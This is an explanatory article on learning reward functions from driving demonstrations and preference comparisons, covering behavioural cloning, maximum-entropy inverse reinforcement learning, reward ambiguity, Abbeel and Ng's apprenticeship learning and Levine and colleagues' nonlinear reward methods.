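# Learning reward functions from demonstrations of lane and behaviour preferences

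## Background: why learn a reward instead of copying the driver

Reward learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers what a person wants from recordings of how the person acts. The computer learns a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is, or each action in a situation. A robot, a game character or a simulated car can then pick the actions that collect the most reward. Much of the research uses driving, where people act on many preferences they seldom state, such as returning to the right lane whenever it is free or slowing down at the sight of a police car.

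Engineers can also write the reward by hand, and often do, but it is hard to decide how much weight each term should get. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, list preferences that few people would dispute: drivers avoid collisions, stay on the road, like smooth driving and keep near the middle of the lane. It is less clear how many metres of drift are as bad as one hard brake. If the weights are wrong, an optimiser may exploit whatever the formula rewards too much. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give that hazard as one reason to learn from demonstrations instead.

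### A three-lane road

As an example, a simulated car drives on a straight three-lane motorway and makes one decision per second. The state describes the situation at that moment, including the car's lane, its speed and the positions of the cars around it. The action is what the car does next, such as braking, holding its course or moving one lane to the left. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, either outright or by giving each action a probability. One decision and its result make up a step. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over a whole drive or a segment of one. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of someone driving the way they want the task done.

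States contain far more information than most preferences depend on, so many methods reduce them to features, which are measured properties such as the current lane or the distance to the car ahead. Kuefler and colleagues gave their driving networks 51 numbers, including speed, offset from the lane centre, distance to the lane markings on either side, and readings from 20 simulated laser beams. Two or three features are enough for the discussion here.

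Suppose the reward is 1 for every step in the right lane, 0 for a step in any other lane, and minus 50 for a crash, which ends the drive. The total reward of a trajectory is the sum over its steps. A hundred steps in the right lane earn 100. A driver who pulls out for ten of them to pass a lorry earns 90, and one who holds the right lane for 40 steps and then hits the lorry ends on minus 10. So a rule about single steps already ranks whole drives, and it favours overtaking the lorry although it never mentions overtaking. (Many methods also multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1, so that near rewards count for more. The arithmetic below leaves it out.)

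### Copying the driver

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to take the action the driver took in each state, without learning a reward. It needs no simulator and no theory of what the driver wanted, and it can work well. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small neural network on 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator. The network drove for hours without a collision, on routes inside and outside the training set. These drives are some evidence that cloning can work, although the road was otherwise empty, the simulator's map supplied the lane centre at every step, and Kieto reports the long drives as an observation, not a measured result.

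A cloned policy trains on the states the driver visited but must act in the states its own decisions lead to. A good driver seldom drifts toward the verge, so the demonstrations hold few examples of how to recover from there. The cloned car makes a small steering error, reaches a position that few recordings cover, and makes a larger error. This mismatch is called covariate shift. Kieto restates a standard bound on the worst case. If ε is the error rate per step in states the driver visited, and T is the number of steps, the extra penalty the cloned drive accumulates can grow in proportion to T² × ε. The bound is quadratic because the car has T opportunities to err, and one error may spoil up to T of the steps that follow. At 20 decisions per second, a one-minute drive has 1,200 steps, and doubling its length quadruples the bound.

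Steering makes this problem worse. The T² bound assumes that the learner can match the driver's action exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for "change lane or stay" but unrealistic for a steering angle that can take any value. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and the system damps disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and so can plain cloning if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states.

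Driving models in 2026 still have this problem. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. One benchmark starts each model from a recorded moment of a human drive and scores only its plan for the next four seconds. The four models with scores on this benchmark managed 86 to 95 per cent of the turns. When six models had to drive through the junction themselves, in simulators reconstructed from real driving data, they passed 36 per cent on average and the best passed 68 per cent. Small heading errors decided many of the outcomes. Rotating the car by four degrees in the worse direction at the junction entry made the tested models fail a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, while a sideways shift of five centimetres had almost no effect.

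DAgger (dataset aggregation) tries to fix cloning by changing the training data. The learner drives, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19 per cent of the turns in one simulator. They raised the pass rate to 51 per cent with recorded driving, and then to 76 per cent with DAgger. Without the expert's labels for the learner's own states, the final rate was nine points lower, so those labels explain part of the gain and extra training explains the rest.

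DAgger needs an expert on call, and it doesn't solve a second problem, which is traffic unlike that in the demonstrations. If the driver recorded only an empty road and stayed in the right lane throughout, a perfect copy will stay in the right lane even behind a lorry moving at walking pace, because the recordings don't show how the driver responds to slow traffic. Gammelli and colleagues give a city example, in which a cloned car learns to turn right at a particular intersection but hasn't learned what to do at intersections the expert never visited. A learner that had inferred that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs could plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

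### Inferring the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains it. Most IRL algorithms repeatedly adjust the reward to explain the demonstrations better, then improve the policy under the adjusted reward, until little changes.

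A reward function assigns a value to every state and action, whereas recorded actions cover only the states in the recordings. A car that has drifted toward the barrier can therefore still compare steering back with carrying on. As Kuefler and colleagues point out, a reward also captures how bad different mistakes are. Hard braking is mildly bad and a collision is terrible, so a policy that maximises the total reward over a drive will brake hard to avoid a collision. The learned values may not be reliable in such moments, though, because a driver who never came close to a crash has shown very little about how bad a crash is.

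IRL takes more computation than cloning because it has to solve the driving problem repeatedly while it searches for a reward. Turning that reward into a policy takes a further step, either practice in a simulator or planning with a model of how cars move, and the result depends a good deal on that step. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to IRL that learns from recordings alone. Practice in a simulator helps, for example in one imitation method that lets the learner drive there during training. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives an error for this method that grows only linearly with the length of the drive, compared with quadratically in the worst case for cloning.

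Early IRL used a weighted sum of features as the reward and learned the weights. A reward network replaces the weighted sum with a neural network trained on human data. It takes a state, or a state and an action, as a list of numbers and outputs a single number, the reward for that step. Adding up these rewards gives the total for a trajectory. Because a single camera image may not contain enough information, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) first passes the sequence of images through a network with a memory, then feeds the result to the reward network.

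A network can represent preferences that a weighted sum of the same features cannot, such as preferring the right lane except just before a slip road. Learned rewards can also be very large. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a route-preference function for Google Maps with 360 million parameters. Its developers fitted it to 110 million trips, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The drawback of such complex rewards is that people cannot see what the car prefers by looking at the parameters, as they could with two weights.

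### From rewards to probabilities

People do not drive perfectly, even by their own standards, so a learner needs a formula that links reward to behaviour and leaves room for lapses. For demonstrations, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the maximum-entropy model:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ (the Greek letter tau) is a trajectory, P(τ) is the probability that the driver produces it, and R(τ) is its total reward. exp(R(τ)) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power R(τ). Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories the driver could have chosen, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the original version, R(τ) is a weighted sum of the feature totals along the trajectory, with one weight per feature.

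If three possible drives have total rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the formula gives them probabilities of 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. Drives with equal rewards are equally likely, and a drive with one point more than another is e times as likely. The size of the rewards therefore matters as well as their order. Doubling all three keeps their order but describes a more consistent driver, who picks the best drive 88 per cent of the time.

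The name comes from the reason for choosing this formula. Many probability distributions over drives have the same average feature totals as the driver, and this one has the most entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that match. The formula as printed assumes that each action has a certain result. With random traffic, an approximate version also multiplies in the probabilities of what the traffic does. Training raises the probability of the demonstrations. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, it does this by adjusting the weights until the model's expected feature totals match the driver's. For example, if the driver spends 90 steps in the right lane and the current model's expected total is 60, the weight on the right lane goes up.

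Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips outside the training set, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a route predicted from travel time alone. This suggests that the drivers considered more than travel time when choosing a route.

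People can also supply evidence without driving at all. In a preference comparison a person watches two trajectories and says which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns rewards into a prediction of the answer:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

A and B are the two trajectories, R(A) and R(B) are their total rewards, and P(A ≻ B) is the probability that the person prefers A to B. This probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50 per cent when they are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by one point and 95 per cent when A leads by three. Christiano and colleagues applied the model to short clips of behaviour in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

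To train a reward network on comparisons, a program computes the total reward for each run in a pair and penalises the network by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's answer. If the network assigns a probability of 73 per cent to one run being preferred, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses that run and 1.31 if they choose the other. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses this penalty to train a reward for automated vehicles from people's judgements of which of two simulated runs was more ethical.

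Bradley–Terry is the maximum-entropy formula applied to a choice between only two trajectories. The drives with totals of 3 and 2 had probabilities of 70.5 and 26 per cent. If they were the only options, their probabilities would be 73 and 27 per cent, which is the same ratio. In practice, finding Z for a demonstration requires the learner to work out or sample everything else the driver could have done, whereas a comparison already specifies the only alternative.

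### The guard rail

Neither formula solves the following problem. A driver spends 100 steps in the right lane. A guard rail runs along the road's entire right edge, so a step is near the rail exactly when it is in the right lane. Three reward functions give this demonstration the same total, but their totals differ on a new road where the rail is on the left.

| Reward function | Total for the demonstration | New road: right lane, per step | New road: left lane, per step | Where the car drives |
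|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the right lane | 100 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 1 for being near the rail | 100 | 0 | 1 | Left |
| 0.5 for each | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Right or left, indifferently |

More drives or comparisons from the old road will not help distinguish the three functions. Any drive there contains as many right-lane steps as near-rail steps, so the two weights affect its total reward only through their sum, which is 1 in every row of the table. Each possible drive therefore has the same probability under all three functions, and all three predict the same answer to every comparison. Testing on held-out data from the same road cannot distinguish them either, which is one reason a learned reward can predict well and still produce bad driving.

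Something other than the evidence has to break the tie. A designer may leave the rail out of the features. A penalty on squared weights, commonly used to reduce overfitting, favours splitting the weight evenly, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². For a network that takes images as input, the outcome depends on training details that nobody chose with guard rails in mind.

Cloning has the same problem, since a cloned car may steer by the rail and follow it to the left. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) identifies the lack of a causal model as one source of poor generalisation in cloned drivers. Kuefler and colleagues found in practice that their networks could come to rely on the car's previous action at the expense of the other inputs, so they removed that action from the inputs.

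IRL research has dealt with ambiguity from early on. Ziebart and colleagues note that many sets of weights make a demonstration optimal, even a set of zeros, because all drives are equally good when the reward is zero. Their formula rules out the zeros, which would predict a driver who wanders between lanes at random. It cannot rule out the rail as the explanation, because the rail and the lane always occur together on this road. Rawat and Rust describe another family of rewards, which differ by "shaping" terms and lead to identical behaviour in one environment but possibly not in the next.

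Evidence from a situation where the explanations make different predictions helps to tell them apart. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can identify an agent's rewards, up to a constant, after seeing the agent in two environments whose dynamics differ enough. Telling the lane reward from the rail reward takes less than that. A drive on a road with the rail on the left would help, as would asking the driver to choose between ten steps in the right lane away from the rail and ten steps in the left lane beside it. The lane reward predicts the right lane with a probability above 99.99 per cent, the rail reward predicts the left lane with equally high probability, and the even split gives each a probability of 50 per cent. One answer nearly rules out either the lane reward or the rail reward. Five answers in a row for the right lane are 32 times more probable under the lane reward than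 under the split. This is a good argument for asking people questions as well as watching them, provided someone thinks to ask about the rail.

### When the cue is missing

Transfer means using a reward from one environment to train or plan in another. The new environment may lack a cue, meaning a feature that signalled in the training data when or where a preference applied. Without the cue, what the car should do depends on why the driver behaved as they did. In some experiments, the researcher settles this by writing a true reward that defines success and is hidden from the learner. With a human driver, somebody has to judge what the car should do.

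A driver who slows down near police cars presumably wants to avoid fines, so a car that learns from this driver should not slow down when there are no police nearby. A reward that favours low speed only near police cars is enough to produce this behaviour. The risk is that the learned reward favours low speed everywhere, which would make the car crawl along an empty motorway.

If the driver in the guard rail example simply likes the right lane, the preference should persist when the rail is gone, because the rail only accompanied it. But a reward based on the rail is then zero in every lane, so the car has no reason to keep right. Dropping the preference when the cue is missing is therefore correct for the police car but wrong for the rail. Contrast in the data can reveal which case applies. Recordings of normal speed on stretches without police show that the slowing depends on the police.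 If a police car is in view in every recording, the learner can't tell whether the slowing depends on it, just as it can't tell whether the lane preference depends on the rail.

A learned reward can also be wrong for feature values outside the range of the training data, where the driver has given no evidence. Suppose the reward at each step is 1 minus a tenth of the distance to the rail in metres. In training the distance ran from 0 to 10 metres, so the reward stayed between 0 and 1. The new road has no rail, but the software still needs a distance, so it enters the sensor's limit of 100 metres. The reward at every step is now minus 9. A hundred steps of faultless driving total minus 900, while an immediate crash carries a penalty of 50 and ends the drive, so a car that maximises this reward will crash as soon as it can. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, it at least changes linearly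 outside the training range, and an engineer can check beforehand how it will go wrong. A neural network's output there depends on its architecture and on accidents of training.

Removing the rail can take away something that accompanied the preference and, at the same time, push a feature outside its training range. Demonstrations or questions that separate the lane from the rail can correct a wrong preference, while an out-of-range value needs a better encoding of "no rail" or an alarm. Gammelli and colleagues describe cloning systems that estimate their own confidence and call in the expert when it falls below a threshold. A reward network could use the same kind of check before anyone optimises its output.

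## Five driving styles learned from two-minute demonstrations

The earliest case used a small highway simulator at Stanford University. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that they can drive but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. Instead, they had a person drive in the simulator for two minutes, then used an algorithm to find reward weights that lead to similar driving.

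### Feature expectations

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each state s has a list φ(s) of k feature values, each between 0 and 1, and its reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), where w is the list of weights. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the reward for a step lies between −1 and 1.

With a reward of this kind, the total for a drive depends only on the feature totals. Abbeel and Ng define the feature expectations of a policy π as

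μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(s_t) ]

where t counts the steps, γ is the discount factor and E means the average over all the drives the policy might produce. The policy's expected total reward is then w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward under every possible set of weights, however different they look from the passenger seat.

Averaging a human driver's recordings gives an estimate of μ, the driver's feature expectations. A lane feature is 1 when the car is in that lane and 0 otherwise, so after rescaling, its expectation is roughly the share of driving time spent in that lane. Someone who spends three quarters of a drive in the right lane and the rest in the middle has feature expectations of about 0.75 for right, 0.25 for middle and 0 for left.

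### Guess, solve, repeat

The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the driver beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

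Abbeel and Ng give two ways of doing step 2. The max-margin method finds the weight vector of length 1 or less that maximises the driver's smallest lead over the earlier policies. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem when it separates one group of points from another. The projection method doesn't need a support vector machine solver. It keeps a running blend, μ̄, of the earlier policies' feature expectations and sets the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, where μ_E is the driver's feature expectations. After each new policy, it moves μ̄ toward that policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point closest to μ_E.

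If the driver above is on an empty three-lane road and the first policy always drives in the left lane, the first weights are 0.75 for right, 0.25 for middle and minus 1 for left. The best policy for these weights is to stay in the right lane. The blend moves to 0.875 right and 0.125 left, so the second weights are minus 0.125 for right, 0.25 for middle and minus 0.125 for left. The right lane now has a negative weight, even though the driver spent most of the drive there, because the blend contains too much of it. The best policy is now to stay in the middle lane. In the third round the weights are 0.059, 0.039 and minus 0.099, and the right lane is best again. The weights in any one round therefore reflect the errors left by the earlier attempts, and they shrink as the blend approaches the driver's behaviour.

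Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after a number of rounds that grows roughly as k log k in the number of features, k, and as 1/ε² in the tolerance, ε. Syed and Schapire cut the dependence on k to log k in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues showed that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. They added steps that take weight away from unhelpful earlier policies, so that the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε).

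The result is a list of policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the driver whatever the true weights are. Which one depends on those weights, which are unknown. A designer can test the policies and pick one, or the car can choose one at random before each drive, with probabilities set so that its average behaviour matches the driver's. In the example, a car that spends three out of four drives entirely in the right lane and the fourth entirely in the middle lane matches the driver's average exactly, though no single drive resembles the demonstration.

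### Why matching the features is enough

Suppose a policy π has feature expectations within ε of the driver's, measured as straight-line distance, and let w* be the driver's unknown weights. The difference in expected total reward is

|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| = |w* · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The first step collects terms. The second applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a weighted sum of gaps by the length of the weight vector times the length of the gap vector. The last step holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1.

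The bound depends on the unknown weights only through their length, so there is no need to find them. Gammelli and colleagues write in their textbook account that it is enough to learn a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. This avoids the guard-rail problem on the road where the driver gave the demonstration. A car that matches the driver's right-lane steps and near-rail steps does well whichever of the two the driver cared about. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in that approximation.

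Syed and Schapire point out that the bound also guarantees the learner will do "almost as badly" as the expert. In their driving simulator, a deliberately bad driver had 2.23 collisions per second, and so did the car trained on that driver with the projection method. Their alternative method requires knowing in advance which features are good and which are bad, then optimises for the least favourable weights consistent with that knowledge. It learned from the same driver and had no collisions. This works for collisions because they are obviously bad, but it is often unclear whether driving in a particular lane is good or bad. For such features, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative, which makes the method go back to simply mimicking the expert on them.

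The guarantee requires a good estimate of the driver's feature expectations. With 15 features, an allowed loss of 0.1 per step and 95 per cent confidence, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations as sufficient for this. They used one for each driving style. The formula covers the worst case, so one may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

### The simulator and the five styles

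The simulated car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. Its five actions are to steer to one of the three lanes or to drive alongside the road on the left or the right. Since it can't brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features record which lane or verge the car is in. The other ten record the distance in car lengths to the closest car in the same lane, where zero means a collision.

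One of the two researchers demonstrated these styles:

- **Nice:** avoid collisions above all, and prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the verge.
- **Nasty:** hit as many cars as possible.
- **Right lane nice:** drive in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars there.
- **Right lane nasty:** drive on the right verge, but return to the road to hit cars in the right lane.
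- **Middle lane:** stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars.

Each two-minute demonstration gave 1,200 samples. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. They report that the algorithm could mimic every style "qualitatively", but they could not score the driving because it had no true reward. A separate experiment on a 128-by-128 grid did have a true reward, and there their method came close to the expert's performance with a few demonstrations, far fewer than simpler copying methods needed.

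The published feature expectations give some idea of how closely the learned driving matched the demonstrations. The nice demonstrator spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane, 20 per cent in the middle and 13 per cent in the left. The learned car spent 60, 23 and 9 per cent. Over the six features Abbeel and Ng printed, the straight-line distance between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the learned car's is about 0.05 or less for every style except nasty, where it is 0.19. The nasty demonstrator spent about 47 per cent of the time in each of the middle and right lanes, while the learned car spent 32 per cent in the middle and 58 per cent in the right. The learned car was also in collision slightly more often, 13.3 per cent of the time compared with the demonstrator's 11.7 per cent.

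### The learned weights

These are the weights that produced the selected policies:

| Style | Collision | Left verge | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
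| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, but that the values generally make intuitive sense. The collision weights, for example, are negative for the nice styles, positive for the nasty styles, and close to zero for the middle-lane style, whose driver ignored other cars.

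The lane weights are less convincing. In the nice style, the weight for the right lane is 0.0240 higher than for the middle lane, but the weight for the middle lane is only 0.0001 higher than for the left, a difference that could be due to rounding. The reward therefore barely reflects the demonstrator's preference for the middle lane over the left. The learned car still spent two and a half times as long in the middle lane as in the left, probably because of the road layout, since a car that leaves the right lane to pass reaches the middle lane first.

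In every row, the five lane and verge weights add up to zero, apart from rounding. This is expected, because the algorithm derives the weights from the differences between the driver's time shares and those of a blend of earlier policies, and both sets of shares add up to 1. The weights therefore partly reflect the earlier policies. The middle-lane demonstrator spent no time in either the left or the right lane, but the right lane's weight is nearly twice as negative as the left's, most likely because the earlier policies had spent more time on the right.

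### On an empty road

The table contains only six of the 15 weights. It omits the nine for the distance features, which matter in traffic. In the right-lane-nasty style, for example, the printed weights alone imply that the car should stay in the right lane, which earns slightly more reward than the verge and has cars to hit. But the learned car spent 73 per cent of the time on the verge, so the omitted weights must have led it there.

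On a road with no other cars, the distance features should have the same value in every lane, so only the lane weights affect which lane is best. An optimal policy drives in the lane with the highest weight, even if that weight is only slightly higher than the others.

For nice, right lane nice and middle lane, this gives what the demonstrator asked for. The nasty car settles in the right lane, though nobody told it to prefer a lane and a driver who only wants to hit cars has no reason to care about lanes when there are none to hit. The demonstrator may have kept to the middle and right lanes because the targets were there, or out of habit, and the recording doesn't show which. This unrequested preference could also matter in light traffic. Leaving out the distance weights, a tenth of a second in contact with another car adds about as much reward as spending half a second in the right lane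 instead of the left, so the car may pass up a target in the left lane.

The instruction for the right-lane-nasty style was to drive on the verge and come onto the road only to hit another car. But on an empty road, the learned reward is 0.0026 higher in the right lane than on the verge, so the car comes onto the road and stays there.

If the middle lane is closed, the middle-lane reward makes the car drive on the grass, because both verges score higher than either remaining lane. The demonstrator expressed no preference for the verges over those lanes. The verge weights are close to zero, probably because the earlier policies spent little time there.

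### Performance without the reward

None of this contradicts the guarantee, which covers performance in the environment where the driver gave the demonstration. The feature expectations are also specific to that environment. A car on a two-lane road can't spend 20 per cent of its time in the middle lane, so it has to use the weights to decide what to do instead, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the weights are right. Abbeel and Ng report no results from a different road. Ge, in course slides also titled *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, labels one driving video as the learned policy in a "testing world", but gives no measurements.

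The ambiguity was already known in 2004. Ng and Russell (2000) had named it as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that it remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Researchers who want to transfer a reward from a test track to city streets, the example in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026), must first adopt a convention for choosing one of the many rewards that fit.

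Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this can hurt performance when rewards are weighted sums, as in the highway simulator. They generated artificial worlds with 20 states each, which shared a reward but differed in where each action led. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method on 1,000 new worlds and recorded its worst shortfall from the expert. When all the demonstrations came from one world, inverse reinforcement learning did slightly worse than behavioural cloning, falling short by 0.18 compared with 0.15. When the demonstrations rotated through ten quite different worlds, the learned reward's shortfall dropped to 0.03. The worlds are tiny and the experts are simulated, but this is fairly strong evidence that a reward inferred in one environment does not necessarily transfer any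 better than a copied policy.

Choosing the environments well also helps. In a set of 100 mazes, Villin and colleagues did as well with 20 demonstrations from mazes chosen to be informative as with 100 from mazes taken in turn. The selection rule often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal and so wandered at random, which revealed that all the squares within reach were equally good. Two minutes of the nasty driver on an empty road would have served the same purpose, because with nothing to hit, the driver would have favoured a lane only out of a preference for it.

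## Speed rules tied to police cars and the right lane, tested on new highways

Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum suits a preference for particular lanes, because each lane can have its own weight. A preference for slowing down only near police depends on two features at once, speed and the distance to the nearest police vehicle. Levine, Popović and Koltun developed a method for learning such preferences in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), and a second method in 2011.

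They tested both methods on two rules. Under the police rule, the driver goes as fast as possible, but keeps to at most twice the speed of traffic whenever a police vehicle is within two car-lengths. Under the right-lane rule, the same limit applies in the rightmost lane, whether or not police are nearby. The simulated highway has three lanes, and all other vehicles move at one constant speed. The learner's car can drive at 1, 2, 3 or 4 times that speed. Each of the other vehicles is a car or a motorcycle, and either police or civilian.

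### Why separate weights cannot express the police rule

Let f be the extra reward that a weighted sum gives for driving at speed 4 instead of speed 2, and let p be the reward for having police within two car-lengths.

| Situation | Reward at speed 2 | Reward at speed 4 | Gain from speeding | Gain the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No police nearby | 0 | f | f | Positive |
| Police within two car-lengths | p | p + f | f | Negative |

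The gain from speeding is f in both rows, so it can't be positive in one and negative in the other. Changing p doesn't help, because p adds the same amount at both speeds. Replacing the weights with curved functions of speed and of police distance fails for the same reason, as long as the reward adds the two functions.

The value of p still affects how the car drives, but in odd ways. If p is negative, the car earns more reward by spending less time near police, so the penalty encourages it to speed past them. At speed 4 it gains three car-lengths on a police car in the time it would gain one at speed 2, so it gets past in a third of the time. If p is positive and large enough, the car drops to speed 1 and stays near the police.

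The table for the right-lane rule is the same, with the right lane in place of police. Here a weighted sum can still produce acceptable driving if the right lane has a low weight, because the car then stays out of that lane and speeds elsewhere. But if roadworks force the car into the right lane, it will drive at full speed there.

A feature that equals 1 only when the car is speeding near police would solve the problem if it had a large negative weight. An engineer who knew the rule could add this feature by hand, but that would leave little to learn.

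### Building the combined feature

The 2010 method builds such features itself. It starts with many simple features and joins the relevant ones into "and" statements, such as "speed is above 2 and police are within two car-lengths". It returns these statements and a reward for each. Levine and colleagues point out that the reward then applies in any new environment where the simple features are well defined.

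The "lawful" driver obeys the right-lane rule, and the "outlaw" slows only for police. The scores below compare the learned policies with each driver. Feature distance is the gap between the policy's feature expectations and the driver's.

| Method | Right-lane rule: wrong actions | Feature distance | Average speed | Police rule: wrong actions | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
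| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| 2010 method | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| Boosted planning, given a hint | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

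Maximum margin planning also learns a weighted sum. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it produced cars that mostly drove slowly, at the speed of traffic. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers a mixture of policies, and a single policy from that mixture can still be far from the demonstrated behaviour. The boosted version of maximum margin planning adds features from decision trees. In the row shown, it started with a feature that the researchers knew was relevant, indicating whether the car is at speed 1.

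This boosted version matched the lawful driver's average speed exactly and predicted almost as many actions correctly as the 2010 method. But in videos that Levine and colleagues made on a stretch of highway not used for training, its lawful car sometimes speeds in the right lane, and its outlaw car often speeds near police. Average speed and prediction accuracy would barely reveal this behaviour. Feature distance is a better indicator, at 0.088 for the boosted version and 0.025 for the 2010 method.

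The 2010 method did less well when Choi and Kim (2013) tested it on the police rule in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Given 200 steps of optimal driving, it learned a reward very different from the true one. It allows only one combined feature per state, and Choi and Kim attribute its weaker results in a separate grid-world test to this limit. Their own method allows several combined features to overlap, and in the grid world it needed 4 where the 2010 method produced 21.

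### A smooth reward with learned relevance

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine and colleagues dropped the "and" statements. Their second method assumes only that similar situations have similar rewards, and it learns from the demonstrations which situations count as similar.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any demonstrations, it treats the rewards of all situations as draws from a joint normal distribution with a mean of zero. A formula called the kernel says how strongly the rewards of two situations, x and y, vary together:

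k(x, y) = β × exp(−½ Σ Λₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²)

Here xₖ and yₖ are the values of feature k in the two situations, β is the overall variance of the reward, and Λₖ is the relevance weight of feature k. If two situations differ only in the distance to police, by two car-lengths, and that feature has a relevance weight of 1, their rewards have a correlation of exp(−2), or 0.14. If the weight is 0, the correlation is 1 and both situations must have the same reward.

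The sum inside the kernel covers all the features, so "fast near police" differs from both "fast on an open road" and "slow near police". It can therefore have a low reward while the other two have high ones, without anyone supplying a feature that combines speed with nearness to police.

The learner doesn't estimate a separate reward for every state. It estimates rewards at a set of inducing points, which are the feature values of every state in the demonstrations plus some randomly chosen extra states, and fills in the rest from the kernel. It adjusts these rewards, β and the relevance weights together to maximise the sum of two terms:

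log P(demonstrated actions | reward) + log P(rewards at the inducing points, β, Λ)

The first term comes from the maximum-entropy model, here applied to single decisions. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the expected total reward after taking it, so the model allows for imperfect driving. The second term favours simple reward functions and includes a penalty of Σ log(1 + Λₖ) on the relevance weights, which encourages relevance to be concentrated in few features. For example, the penalty is 2 log 2, or 1.39, for two features with a relevance of 1 each, but log 3, or 1.10, for one feature with a relevance of 2.

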